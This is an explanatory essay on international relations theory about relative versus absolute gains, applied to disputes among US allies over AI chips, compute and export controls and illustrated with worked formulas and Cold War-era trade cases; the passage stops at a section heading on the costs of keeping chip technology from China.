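# Relative gains and friction among allies over artificial intelligence

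## What relative gains are, and why they might matter between friends

In international relations, a state's absolute gain from a deal is what it gets, whatever others get. Its relative gain is what it gets compared with what its partner gets. If a trade agreement adds $10 billion to one economy and $16 billion to another, both states make absolute gains, but the first gains $6 billion less than the second. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s over which kind of gain governments act on, and in particular whether a government would turn down a profitable deal because its partner would profit more.

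That argument now extends to artificial intelligence. American companies build most of the strongest AI systems and design most of the chips that run them. US allies, meaning states that have a defense treaty with the United States, such as Japan, South Korea, Canada and most of Europe, buy these systems and supply many of the machines and parts they depend on. So do US partners, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which work closely with Washington without a defense treaty. Since 2022 these governments have cooperated on AI while quarreling over which chips may go where, who pays for data centers and whose rules bind the companies. Since a US order in June 2026 cut off foreign users of two leading models, they have also quarreled over who may use the best systems at all. Some of these quarrels may come from worry that a friend is gaining more, but several other motives would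 produce much the same quarrels and would call for a different remedy.

### The realist claim

Realism explains international politics mainly by the distribution of power among states. It starts from anarchy, which here means only that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises or rescue them. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that an insecure state that could profit from working with another must still ask who will profit more, because the other may later use the larger share to harm it. A state can spend its gains on weapons, and an engineer who can design a civilian radar can design a military one. Economists call the effect of one state's gains from trade on another state's safety a security externality.

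The argument applies even if the partner is not hostile now. A government may completely trust a partner's present leaders, but it cannot know who will lead that country in twenty years or what they will want.

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, turned this reasoning against a rival school, neoliberal institutionalism. Institutionalists such as Robert Keohane accepted that states live in anarchy but held that the main obstacle to cooperation is cheating. Their usual model was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post by a political scientist, gives a numerical example. Each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 10. Both therefore defect,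 and over three rounds each loses 15 instead of the 3 they would have lost by cooperating throughout. Institutionalists concluded that states need treaties and organizations that expose cheating and make future dealings depend on present conduct.

Grieco replied that an agreement can fail even if nobody cheats. If both sides keep every promise and one pulls ahead as a result, he argued, the other has good reason to leave, because states want above all "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities." Such states, which he called "defensive positionalists," will give up large absolute gains to avoid falling behind, but they do not set out to widen their own lead.

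### Grieco's formula and a worked example

Grieco wrote the claim down as an equation:

U = V − k(W − V)

U is the deal's utility to the state, counting everything the state cares about. V is the state's own payoff and W is its partner's, so W − V is the gap in the partner's favor. The coefficient k is the state's sensitivity to that gap. At k = 0 the state considers only its own payoff, as institutionalists assume. At k = 1 a one-unit gap in the partner's favor cancels one unit of the state's own gain. When the partner gets less than the state, W − V is negative and the gap adds to the state's utility.

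Grieco expected k to be lower between long-standing allies than between long-standing adversaries, and higher for a state in relative decline or where a gain converts easily into military strength. But he held that it stays above zero even among allies, because no alliance is guaranteed to last. Most of the states concerned with AI have been friends for decades, which should keep k low, but gains in AI convert unusually easily into military strength, which should raise it. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) points out that the systems that raise productivity can also speed up intelligence analysis, military planning and the search for flaws in other people's software.

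If a chip deal gives an ally 10 units of gain (V) and the United States 16 (W), the gap is 6, so the ally's utility is 10 − 6k.

| Ally's sensitivity (k) | Ally's utility | Ally's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Accepts |
| 1 | 4 | Accepts |
| 1.67 | About 0 | Indifferent |
| 2 | −2 | Refuses |

The ally refuses once k exceeds 10/6, or about 1.67, even though the deal would leave it 10 units richer.

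Suppose the United States gives the ally 3 of its 16 units, perhaps as a discount on the chips. Both sides end with 13, so the bracket is zero and k no longer matters. The United States is still 13 units better off than with no deal, so it has reason to make the transfer. A much smaller transfer would often be enough. At k = 2, a transfer of 0.4 leaves the ally with 10.4 and the United States with 15.6. The gap of 5.2, multiplied by k, subtracts 10.4 from the ally's utility and brings it to zero, so the ally would accept the deal for any transfer above 0.4. As k rises, the necessary transfer approaches 3 but never exceeds it.

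So on Grieco's own formula, compensation can always settle a quarrel of this kind between two states, provided the gains can move from one state to the other. That condition matters a lot for AI. A government can pay for a data center or cut the price of a chip, but it cannot so easily hand over what an American laboratory learns from using the extra revenue to train its next model.

The example also assumes that the ally loses nothing by refusing. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, made this his first complaint against Grieco, arguing that a state compares a deal with the situation it will be in without the deal, which may be bad. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. Similarly, if turning down the chip deal would leave the ally's firms stranded, a loss of 5, then the ally accepts as long as 10 − 6k is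 greater than −5, and the breaking point rises from 1.67 to 2.5.

Lieshout also showed that Grieco's formula predicts fewer refusals than his verbal rule, which has a state stay out of any arrangement from which its partner gains more. In Lieshout's example, one state gets 25 and the other 60. Under the verbal rule, the first state refuses. Under the formula with k at 0.7, its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so it joins. When k is below 1, as one would expect among allies, the formula predicts a refusal only if the gap is larger than the state's entire gain. The United States would therefore have to gain more than twice as much as its ally, and in practice much more than twice, before a mildly sensitive ally refused.

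### What decides how much friends mind

The formula treats k as a given, and much of the later criticism starts there. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that both schools had explained different behavior by assuming different preferences. In his model, states care only about their own payoffs, and only their situation changes. When a state can use force with little loss to itself, it can use a present advantage to conquer its neighbors later, so they behave as though relative gains mattered to them. When the losses from fighting would be too great to make force worthwhile, the same states take the profitable deal. On this account, a concern for relative gains results from danger, so explaining the concern requires explaining the danger.

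Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, describes how such danger can reinforce itself. A state that arms to deter its neighbor has less left to enjoy in peace, so war looks less bad by comparison and the neighbor has to arm as well. France and Germany no longer arm against each other, and neither do Japan and the United States. Nothing starts this spiral between such pairs, so by Powell's reasoning k should be close to zero. A richer ally may even be welcome, because it can contribute more to the common defense. The security externality is then positive and k would fall below zero, which Grieco did not allow for.

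Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that relative gains obstruct cooperation when there are only two states, but that the effect shrinks as more states compete. Suppose Washington offers the chip deal, with 10 units for the ally and 16 for itself, to both Japan and South Korea. If Japan refuses because of the 6-unit gap and South Korea accepts, Japan has kept the United States from gaining on it through their own deal but has fallen 10 units behind South Korea. The more neighbors might accept, the more a state stands to lose by refusing. Lieshout adds that two states are also less sensitive to relative gains when their capabilities differ greatly. Few alliances have larger differences than those of the United States, and a chip contract would not make the Netherlands, for example, a military threat to it.

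All this makes pure relative-gains behavior less likely among these particular states. The question remains open because nobody knows how large the gains from AI will be. Powell's argument also depends on force being too costly to use, so a technology that changed the cost of force would change k.

### Four other explanations of the same quarrel

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* goes further than Powell and calls the whole debate misconceived. It argues that when two states divide a dollar, a bigger piece for one is a smaller piece for the other, so every division is relative. That is true of dividing things, but the argument conflates two attitudes that the formula separates. A state can want more of the dollar because it wants the money, or because it wants the other side not to have it.

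Wanting the money is ordinary bargaining over shares. Here k is zero, and the ally in the example objects to getting 10 because it thinks it could get 14. From outside, this looks just like a relative-gains dispute, because in both cases the ally calls the split unfair and demands compensation, and a side payment ends the dispute. The difference is whether a state will give up some of its own gain to hold its partner down. If the ally can choose between the original deal, with 10 for itself and 16 for the United States, and a smaller one that gives each side 9, it takes the 10 if it is only bargaining. If its k is 1, it takes the 9, because the gap of 6 in the original deal reduces the value of the 10 to 4, while the equal split is still worth 9 to it. A take-it-or-leave-it offer also works as a test, since a bargainer will complain but accept, while a state that cares enough about the gap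 will refuse.

A government may instead fear leakage, the passing of controlled chips, models or know-how through a friendly country to a rival, in practice nearly always China. Such a government would not mind if its ally's profit doubled, as long as the chips stayed in the ally's country. Audits, hardware tracking and limits on resale help address this fear, but payments do not, because a payment from Abu Dhabi to Washington does not keep a server from ending up in Shenzhen. If fear of leakage explains restrictions, they should be tightest for countries with close ties to China or weak customs controls, and should have little to do with how fast a country's AI industry is growing.

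Allies fear dependence on the United States more than it fears dependence on them. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the modern account of this fear in their 2019 article "Weaponized Interdependence." They argued that global networks tend to form around a few hubs, and that the state that controls a hub can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). Their cases were financial messaging and the internet. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the idea to AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them.

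Their best precedent is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately blurred the civilian GPS signal for years. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe then built its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived one and China built one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europeans already had GPS for free, so they had little need for a larger share of the benefits. They were hedging by building an alternative while continuing to rely on an ally. Galileo's industrial backers also stood to profit, so fear of being cut off may not have been the only motive, but the project is hard to explain without it. A state with that fear would object to a chip deal even if the payoffs were reversed and it got the 16. Binding guarantees of supply, a second supplier, or capacity of its own would reassure it.

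The last explanation is domestic politics. A deal that enriches a country as a whole can still ruin some of its companies, and those companies can lobby against it. Modern Diplomacy's *The Illusion of Tech Solidarity*, by the researcher Cheri Pong, cites the $39 billion in direct subsidies under the US CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that pays companies to make chips in the United States. Pong reports that allies saw it as a protectionist measure rather than a shared defense, and that it prompted the European Union to pass a chips act in reply. This could equally be two friends each trying to keep the other from getting ahead or two chip industries that each persuaded a government to pay for factories. If the second description is right, we should see the policy soften when the affected firms get an exemption and harden where they employ many voters. Compensation paid to the national treasury instead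 of the firms should change little.

| Explanation | What the state minds | What would end the dispute | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative gains | The gap in its partner's favor | A transfer that narrows the gap, or a smaller gain for the partner | Tighter chip security |
| Bargaining over shares | The size of its own share | A better offer, even if the partner's gain grows too | A smaller gain for the partner |
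| Leakage | Chips or know-how reaching China | Audits, tracking, limits on resale | Compensation |
| Dependence | The partner's power to cut it off | Guarantees, a second supplier, its own capacity | A larger share of the profit |
| Domestic industry | Losses to particular firms or workers | Relief for those firms | Compensation that bypasses them |

Real disputes rarely fall into just one row. Governments also have reasons to misreport their motives, since "national security" sounds better than "our chipmakers asked for this." The terms a government accepts are usually better evidence of its motive than its opening statements. A state that drops its objection the day it receives an inspection agreement was probably worried about leakage, even if its ministers had been talking about fairness.

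### When the worry is about China

Much recent writing on AI and alliances applies the language of relative gains to China rather than to allies. The September 2026 Chicago Policy Review article argues that Washington benefited for decades from selling technology widely, because doing so spread American standards and paid for the next generation of products. Relative gains matter more against a peer competitor, it argues, since a rival can copy an AI model that is on sale everywhere, or train its own model on that model's answers. The article expects the United States to keep freely selling models below the frontier, the level of the most capable models of the day, but to ration frontier models and give different allies different versions.

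Allies can lose a great deal under such a policy even if no one in Washington minds their success. Suppose the chip deal leaks value worth 4 units to China, and Washington counts each of those units as a loss of 5 to itself. The deal is then worth 16 − 20, or −4, to the United States, so it blocks the sale. The ally loses its 10, even though Washington never counted that gain against the deal. An official from the ally sees a friendly government deny its country a profitable technology and may well conclude that the friend wants to stay ahead. The official would be wrong about the motive, and an offer to share the profits would fail.

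Pong builds a general theory of alliance friction on this asymmetry. The United States, as a dominant power with a challenger close behind, weighs its gains against China's. European states are middle powers that do not see China as the same kind of threat, so they focus on their absolute gains from trade with it. Her examples include STMicroelectronics, a chipmaker jointly controlled by the French and Italian governments, which formalized a $3.2 billion joint venture in Chongqing with the Chinese firm Sanan in 2023. She also points to the slow removal of equipment made by China's Huawei from European mobile networks, with end dates of 2027 in Britain, 2028 in France and 2029 in Germany.

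Her conclusion that a common technology policy is close to impossible is stronger than these cases support. All three governments eventually agreed to phase the equipment out, at some cost to themselves. The delays also have a simpler explanation than a different theory of world politics, which is that Congress paid American carriers to replace their equipment quickly, while European governments tried to spare their operators a sudden bill. But the core of her argument holds up well. An American concern with relative gains toward one state can cause a dispute with a second state over absolute gains. It would be a mistake to count that dispute as evidence of relative-gains thinking among allies, because the American concern is with the first state.

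### Who holds what

Whether one state gains more than another, and which one, depends on what each contributes. No country makes an advanced AI system alone. American firms, Nvidia above all, design the processors, called GPUs, that do most of the computing. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the type of lithography machine needed to print the finest patterns on a chip. Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron supply other essential tools, including machines that coat the silicon with light-sensitive chemicals before printing. TSMC in Taiwan, which has close ties to Washington but no defense treaty, fabricates most of the leading AI chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Woodward and Rogoyski list memory among the components now in short supply. The Gulf monarchies have money to invest and cheap energy, both of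 which data centers need in large amounts.

Each of these positions gives its holder some bargaining power, but Chicago Policy Review observes that none provides everything frontier AI requires. It also observes that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more pressure Washington feels to develop a domestic substitute, so the stronger side evidently fears dependence too.

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, is far more concentrated than the parts that go into it. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the compute that developers use for frontier systems. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps an inventory of large AI computing clusters, found that the United States had about three quarters of the capacity it had identified in March 2025, and China about 15%. Investment is becoming concentrated too, with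 private investment in American AI reaching $285.9 billion in 2025. The cost of staying at the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year.

With a starting position like that, the United States will gain more from most AI deals than its partners. If relative gains drive the friction, objections should come mainly from the allies and be about how far ahead the United States is getting. An American objection to an ally's gains would be more surprising, and would make most sense where a deal could help the partner catch up. The most likely such partner is a Gulf state with enough money and electricity to buy computing power on a scale that no European government has managed.

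## What studies of trade among allies found, from the 1970s to the 1990s

Most of the evidence on relative gains among allies comes from the trade disputes that the United States had with the European Community, the trading bloc that became the European Union, and with Japan between the late 1970s and 1990. The European Community had seemed the ally most likely to catch up with the United States, followed by Japan and later the Gulf states. The evidence is more limited than the length of the theoretical debate suggests: one comparison of trade codes, three industrial disputes and a series of statistical studies of trade among the major powers. Much of it is also consistent with the view that nobody objected to an ally's gain in itself.

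### The Tokyo Round codes

By the 1970s the industrial countries had cut most of their tariffs, and exporters complained more about other obstacles, such as a safety standard that only local firms could meet or a ministry that bought only from domestic firms. The Tokyo Round was a set of negotiations held from 1973 to 1979 under the GATT, the treaty that governed world trade before the World Trade Organization existed. It produced separate codes for the main obstacles. According to the World Bank, the code on technical barriers aimed to keep governments from using regulations and standards to impede trade, and the code on customs valuation replaced many national systems with one neutral one. Other codes dealt with import licenses, subsidies, dumping (selling abroad below the home price) and government purchasing.

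Grieco's *Cooperation among Nations* (1990) used the codes to test institutionalist theory because conditions were close to ideal for it. The United States and the Community's members were rich democracies, nearly all of them belonged to NATO, and their officials met in the same GATT committees year after year. If cheating was the main obstacle to cooperation, and repeated dealings under shared rules could overcome it, the codes should have worked about equally well. Grieco followed them from 1980 to 1987, assessing separately whether governments kept the rules and settled disputes over them, and whether they managed to write further rules.

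The codes on customs valuation, import licensing and dumping caused fairly little trouble, while those on purchasing, technical standards and subsidies led to repeated disputes. The same governments had signed all of them and the same kind of committee oversaw each, so Grieco reasoned that neither cheating nor poor monitoring could explain the difference. He attributed it to expected gains, arguing that the Community held back most where it thought American firms would gain much more than its own.

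Government purchasing shows the pattern well. The code bound only the agencies that each government listed, and the Community's members did not list their telephone, power and railway authorities. The United States wanted telephone equipment covered because its manufacturers were strong there, but the Community refused. The Community had also been leaving out value-added tax when it calculated whether a contract was large enough for the code to apply, which exempted more contracts, and a GATT panel ruled against it in 1984. When the code's members revised it in 1987, they still left out the telephone authorities. The main change was to lower the minimum contract value from 150,000 to 130,000 special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account.

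The comparison's strength is that it keeps the governments the same and varies only the code. But the codes differ in more than how they divide the gains. A customs valuation rule changes how an official fills in a form, while a purchasing rule takes orders away from a particular factory and its workers. European telephone authorities in those years also avoided buying from one another, not just from American firms. The French and German authorities each bought from domestic firms, and the European Community spent much of the late 1980s trying to stop this. Protection of domestic industry explains both refusals, whereas fear that the United States would pull ahead does not explain why a German agency would not buy a French telephone exchange.

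The same doubt applies to standards. In 1987 the United States tried to use the standards code against the Community's ban on beef from cattle raised with growth hormones. The Community blocked the attempt, arguing that the code covered products, not how they were produced. The ban applied to European cattle too and followed a consumer scare in Europe, although American ranchers' lost sales may have suited European farmers.

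### Quarrels over which deal to choose

Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, offered an explanation of such disputes that does not depend on states caring about each other's gains. He argued that institutionalists had focused on how states move from a bad outcome to one that both prefer. That move is often easy, he wrote, and states have more trouble choosing among several good outcomes on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements where one state can do better only if another does worse.

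Suppose two states must choose a technical standard. Standard A gives the first state 3 and the second 2, standard B gives the first 2 and the second 3, and if they choose different standards, both get nothing. Neither state cares what the other gets, and once they have agreed, neither has a reason to cheat, because it would get nothing by leaving the common standard. They will still argue, perhaps for years, because each prefers the standard that gives it 3.

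If the second state now has a sensitivity of k = 1 in Grieco's formula, standard A is worth 2 − 1 = 1 to it and standard B is worth 3 + 1 = 4. It would still accept A over nothing, as it would for any k below 2. But it cares more about getting B, because the difference between the two standards has grown from 1 to 3. A moderate concern for relative gains would therefore mostly show up as harder bargaining.

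In Krasner's account, power settles these contests. Strong states can decide who takes part and who moves first, and they can change the payoffs by linking the matter to another issue. He looked at broadcasting, remote sensing by satellite, the radio spectrum and telecommunications. States that could broadcast or photograph from orbit without help did so, and no strong international regime developed to restrain them. But radio signals interfere with one another, so even powerful states needed rules for the spectrum, and developing countries could use their votes in the International Telecommunication Union to win reserved positions for satellites. Weaker states got much more where strong states needed their cooperation than where their only argument was fairness.

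Krasner leaves open why such arguments sometimes last so long if delay hurts everybody. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that expecting a long relationship makes states keep their promises, because they would lose years of future benefit by cheating, but also raises the stakes of the initial terms. Allies that expect to cooperate for a long time may therefore bargain longer than states that do not. In the example above, the better standard is worth 1 more each year. If the agreement will last 2 years, holding out for that standard can bring in 2, which covers the loss from one year without any agreement. If the agreement will last 20 years, it is worth holding out for up to 10.

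This fits the Tokyo Round about as well as Grieco's account does. The Community expected any purchasing rule to last for decades, so it had reason to fight over the terms even if it did not care about American profits. The American disputes with Japan come closer to a real test, because in at least one of them Washington may have given up something of its own to hold an ally back.

### A fighter, satellites and television

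Michael Mastanduno's "Do Relative Gains Matter?" (1991) examined how American officials responded to Japanese industrial policy in three disputes of the late 1980s. Japan depended on the United States for its defense, but its firms were catching up with or overtaking American ones in one industry after another. Mastanduno expected officials in Washington to worry more about relative gains as America's economic lead shrank and the Soviet threat, which had made a strong Japan welcome, faded.

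His first case was the FSX fighter. *Troubled partnership* (Lorell 1995), written for the US Air Force, gives its history. Japan had wanted to design its own fighter, but under American pressure it agreed to rework General Dynamics's F-16 together with American firms. The two governments signed the agreement in November 1988. The Pentagon and the State Department treated the deal as a matter of alliance relations. The Commerce Department and many members of Congress asked what Japanese companies would learn about building aircraft, and whether they would later use that knowledge to compete with Boeing. The new Bush administration reviewed and reopened the agreement in early 1989. American firms were promised about 40% of the production work, and Washington held back some of the source code for the aircraft's flight controls. The Senate then voted 52 to 47 against a resolution to block the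 deal.

The two changes point to different motives. A government indifferent to how Japan fared would still have wanted a 40% share of the work for the money. Withholding source code brought in no revenue. It made the aircraft harder to build, and Japanese engineers had to write their own flight-control software. In this case the United States seems to have accepted a worse joint product to keep an ally from learning.

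But fear that the technology would leak could have led to the same decision. Americans had learned in 1987 that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped to make quieter submarine propellers. The vote to stop the deal was also partly an attempt to get a better one, because some of the senators who voted that way believed Japan would then buy finished F-16s, which would have brought American factories more work.

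The second case concerned satellites. Japan was using public orders to build up a satellite industry that could not yet compete with the American one. In 1989 the United States named this practice a priority target under a new trade law that allowed it to retaliate with tariffs. Japan gave way in 1990 and agreed that the government and bodies under its influence, including the telephone company NTT, would let foreign companies bid for all satellite orders except those for research satellites. The settlement was not legally binding, but Japan largely kept to it through the 1990s (Sato 1999), and American manufacturers won nearly all of the open orders in that decade.

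Mastanduno counts this as a case in which relative gains shaped policy, because officials wanted to end the protection that was helping a future competitor get started. But opening the market was also the most profitable thing the United States could have asked for, so the case cannot show whether the government wanted to hold back a competitor or to earn the most.

In the third case the worry was as strong as in the other two, but the government did little about it. Japan's public broadcaster had developed high-definition television, and American electronics companies warned that whoever made the sets would also buy the chips, so losing the television industry would mean losing the semiconductor industry too. They asked for $1.35 billion in federal loans, guarantees and grants. The Defense Department was sympathetic. A study published by EPI (1989) describes the department's attempt to halt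 the decline of American chip and television manufacturing on national security grounds, and calls such an initiative unprecedented in US history. The president's economic advisers won the argument against having the government choose industries.

Mastanduno concluded from this that a country's position in the world can create concern about relative gains, but that officials' beliefs and the agencies in charge decide whether the concern becomes policy. He was conceding a considerable amount for someone defending the importance of relative gains. The same president acted on the concern in April over a fighter and ignored it by the end of the year over television, so we cannot predict much about what a state will do from its position.

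A relative gain that looks alarming in a forecast may never occur. Japan's high-definition television system was analog. In 1990 the American company General Instrument proposed a fully digital one, and within a few years the Japanese lead was worth almost nothing. Beltz, a critic of industrial policy at the American Enterprise Institute, argued in 1993 that commercial success depends on consumer taste for products that do not yet exist and on the erratic pace of technical change, and that planners cannot project either one as they would an enemy's tank strength.

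### What a lead can do to an ally

In Robert Powell's model in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, a partner's gain matters only if the partner can profitably use it to wage war. Nobody in Washington thought that Japan would use its gains to attack the United States, so by Powell's reasoning those gains should not have worried American officials.

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Two states trade and then either keep the peace or fight. Trade gives the first state 10 and its partner 16. In the next period, peace is worth 10 to each, while a war gives the winner all 20. A state's chance of winning equals its share of the gains from trade, so the partner's chance is 16/26, or about 62%. Attacking is therefore worth 12.3 to the partner, before subtracting losses from the fighting.

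If fighting lowers each side's payoff by 1, the partner attacks, because it expects 11.3 from attacking and 10 from peace. The first state foresees this, so it expects 16.7 from the richer deal, made up of 10 from trade and 6.7 from the war. It turns that deal down, because a smaller deal that gave each side 8 would leave their chances equal, neither would attack, and the first state would end with 18. If fighting lowers each side's payoff by 4, the partner expects only 8.3 from attacking and stays at peace, so the first state takes the richer deal and ends with 20. Its preferences are the same in both cases, with k at zero. It switches to the richer deal once fighting lowers each side's payoff by more than about 2.3.

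By this reasoning, the United States should have ignored Japanese gains in 1989, and the European Community should have ignored American ones. Neither seems to have done so. Either the quarrels had another source, such as the bargaining Krasner described, or something besides force can make a partner's lead dangerous.

Grieco took the second view in his published debate with both modelers, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). He called Powell's model constructive but argued that it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Leverage is the obvious candidate. A partner that has pulled far ahead can, without military force, demand better terms next time or threaten to withhold what only it can supply. A state might therefore refuse a deal today to protect its position in the next negotiation. The realist prediction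 can then hold among allies, but it becomes less distinctive, because a state that fears leverage is concerned about its own future payoffs and cares about the gap in gains only as far as it creates dependence.

### Do allies trade more with each other?

Case studies usually start from a quarrel, so they tend to overstate how often allies quarrel. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield avoided this problem in "Power Politics and International Trade" (1993) by studying the major powers' trade over the 80 years from 1905, whether or not it caused a dispute. They started from the same security externality as Grieco but expected nearly the opposite for allies. They argued that a government should want to trade with an ally more than commercial profit alone would justify, because the ally's strength adds to its own safety.

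They added that this should hold better in a bipolar world, one with two great powers, than in a multipolar one with several. Before 1914 or 1939 an ally might change sides, and a government that had enriched it would then face a stronger enemy. After 1945 France and West Germany had no alternative to the American alliance, so the United States could count on benefiting from their growth.

Gowa and Mansfield used a gravity model, the standard statistical tool for trade flows, to test whether allies trade more with each other. The model predicts that trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them. Researchers then add a variable for alliances to check whether allied pairs trade more than their size and distance predict. Such models usually work in logarithms, so a coefficient b on the alliance variable means that an alliance multiplies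 trade by e raised to the power b. A coefficient of 0.5, for instance, would mean about 65% more trade. Gowa and Mansfield found that alliances had a direct, large and statistically significant effect on trade, and that the effect was stronger under bipolarity.

Taken at face value, the result counts against the claim that allies hold back from profitable trade, since it suggests that an ally's gain is a reason to trade. But it does not prove that k was below zero. The bipolar period in the data is the Cold War, when the main American allies also shared the GATT, American reconstruction aid and, in Europe, a common market. With so few great powers and only one bipolar period, no regression can fully separate the effect of the alliance from the effects of everything else that came with American leadership.

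Later work supports this doubt. *Contrasting Theories* summarizes another gravity-model study of the major powers from 1907 to 1990, by the political scientists James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Tressa Tabares. The study compared alliances with two other political explanations of trade, similar interests and shared democracy. Allies often have both, so a study that omits them may attribute their effect to the alliance. The researchers found that democracy and common interests raised trade but did not find the same for alliances.

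Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, attributed the inconsistent results to a loose definition of alliance. Many treaties counted as alliances in the data promise only neutrality or consultation, not military help. Long found that states that had promised to defend each other traded more, while states with weaker pacts traded no more than states with none. If the finding holds for newer technologies, American ties with Japan should differ in kind from those with the United Arab Emirates, because only Japan has a defense treaty with the United States.

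Gowa and Mansfield (2004) later proposed a different mechanism in *Alliances, Imperfect Markets, and Major-Power Trade*, drawing on the "new" trade theory, which deals with goods that become cheaper per unit as output grows. A firm that makes such goods for export must spend heavily before it sells anything, and a foreign government can then exploit it by raising a tariff. An alliance makes that less likely, so they expected alliances to increase trade in these goods more than in wheat or cloth, and their data supported this. On this account, alliances help trade because firms trust the relationship enough to build factories, whether or not governments are thinking about their ally's future strength.

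### Trade with enemies, and the number of players

Concern over relative gains should be most likely to restrain trade between states that expect to fight each other. Peter Liberman examined two such pairs in "Trading with the Enemy" (1996): Britain and Germany before the First World War, and the United States and Japan before the Second. In both cases, trade continued for years after leaders had recognized the danger. British voters rejected a party that campaigned for tariffs in 1906, and Germany remained one of Britain's largest trading partners until August 1914. The United States supplied about 80% of Japan's oil. It restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap iron in 1940 but did not cut off most of the oil until the summer of 1941, four years into Japan's war in China.

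The reasons for continuing to trade varied. Other sellers would have taken much of the business, so refusing to trade would have hurt the state that refused more than its rival. American officials also feared, correctly, that an oil embargo would push Japan to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Liberman concluded that concern about relative gains is real but does little to restrain trade when there are several great powers, and that it should restrain trade more when there are only two. The Cold War fits this conclusion, since the United States and its allies kept a joint list of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc.

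There are only two cases, but they bear on the claim at issue, which is about how states behave. If Britain was willing to trade freely with Germany in 1913, it is hard to believe that France would have refused a profitable deal with the United States in 1985 solely because the gains were unequal. Both pairs of states did end up at war, so a realist could say that their leaders were wrong to trade, but that is a separate question from how states behave.

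Duncan Snidal had already worked out why the number of players should matter so much. In his approach a state's utility is a weighted average of its own gain and the difference between its gain and those of other states. Let r be the weight on the difference, from 0 to 1, and let n be the number of states. If the state compares itself with the average of the others, and only one of them takes part in the deal, then

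U = V − rW / (n − 1)

where V is the state's own gain and W its partner's. With two states this is Grieco's formula on a different scale, with r equal to k/(1 + k), so r = 0.8 corresponds to k = 4, and r = 1 describes a state that cares about nothing except the gap. With more states, the partner's gain counts for less, because the partner is only one of several that the state compares itself with.

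For a deal that gives a state 10 and its partner 16, the results are as follows.

| Number of states (n) | Utility at r = 0.8 | Utility at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.8 | −6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 11 | 8.7 | 8.4 |

Adding a third state can be enough to make a state accept a deal it would otherwise refuse, even if it cares only about relative position, because it falls behind its partner by 6 but pulls ahead of the third state by 10. Snidal also found that, even with two states, relative gains do much less harm to cooperation if the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. This applies to Krasner's choice between standards, where neither side was tempted to cheat.

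Grieco replied in the 1993 exchange that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal's result does depend heavily on the averaging. A state that fears one particular country will not feel safer because it has outpaced nine harmless ones. If Japan compares itself only with the United States, the utility at r = 1 stays at −6 however many countries there are, so n has to count only the states that matter for a government's security or bargaining position.

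Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, objected that the result depends on two inaccurate assumptions, one of which concerns how states measure a gain. The choice of measure can reverse which state is gaining on the other. If the ally's economy is worth 100 and the American one 1,000, the deal that gives the ally 10 and the United States 16 widens the gap between them by 6 units, but it makes the ally 10% richer and the United States only 1.6% richer. The ally has reason to object if gains are counted in units, while the United States has reason to object if they are counted in percentages, because the ally is then catching up. Large powers deal mostly with smaller ones, so the choice of measure matters for nearly every American alliance.

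### What would have to hold for AI

The older studies suggest that one ally would refuse a good deal because another would do better out of it only under fairly narrow conditions. The first is that few players count. This would hold for an ally that measured itself against the United States alone, or for an American government that saw one partner as the next competitor, as it saw Japan in 1989. An ally that also compares itself with its neighbors is in Snidal's third row or lower, where refusing mainly helps the neighbors. The dominance of the United States and China in compute is little evidence of how many players count inside the American camp, because those two are rivals.

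The gains would also have to turn into power quickly. A capable AI model may strengthen an army much faster than a television factory, which took years to do so, if it ever did. Between allies, though, the power is much more likely to be leverage than force, so it matters whether the ally could get the same service elsewhere. Governments that fear the conversion of gains into power would be expected to share finished products freely but withhold whatever would let the other side make its own, as the United States did when it agreed to share the F-16 but not all of the source code.

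Finally, the lead would have to last. Suppose one country starts 10% ahead of another. If both grow by 3% a year, it will still be 10% ahead after twenty years. If the early lead speeds up growth, so that the leader grows by 5% a year and the follower by 3%, the leader will be about 62% ahead by then. Some people expect an early lead in AI to grow in this way, because AI systems can help to build their successors. But if followers can copy the leader's methods within months, the lead will shrink, as it did in high-definition television, and a government that turned down a profitable deal to prevent such a lead would have given up the profit unnecessarily.

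None of the disputes among allies from the 1970s to the 1990s met all three conditions. The relationship between the United States and the Soviet Union came closest. It had two players, both could turn technology into weapons quickly, and both expected the rivalry to last. The two countries traded very little.

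## Who bears the cost of keeping chip technology from China, 2022 to 2026

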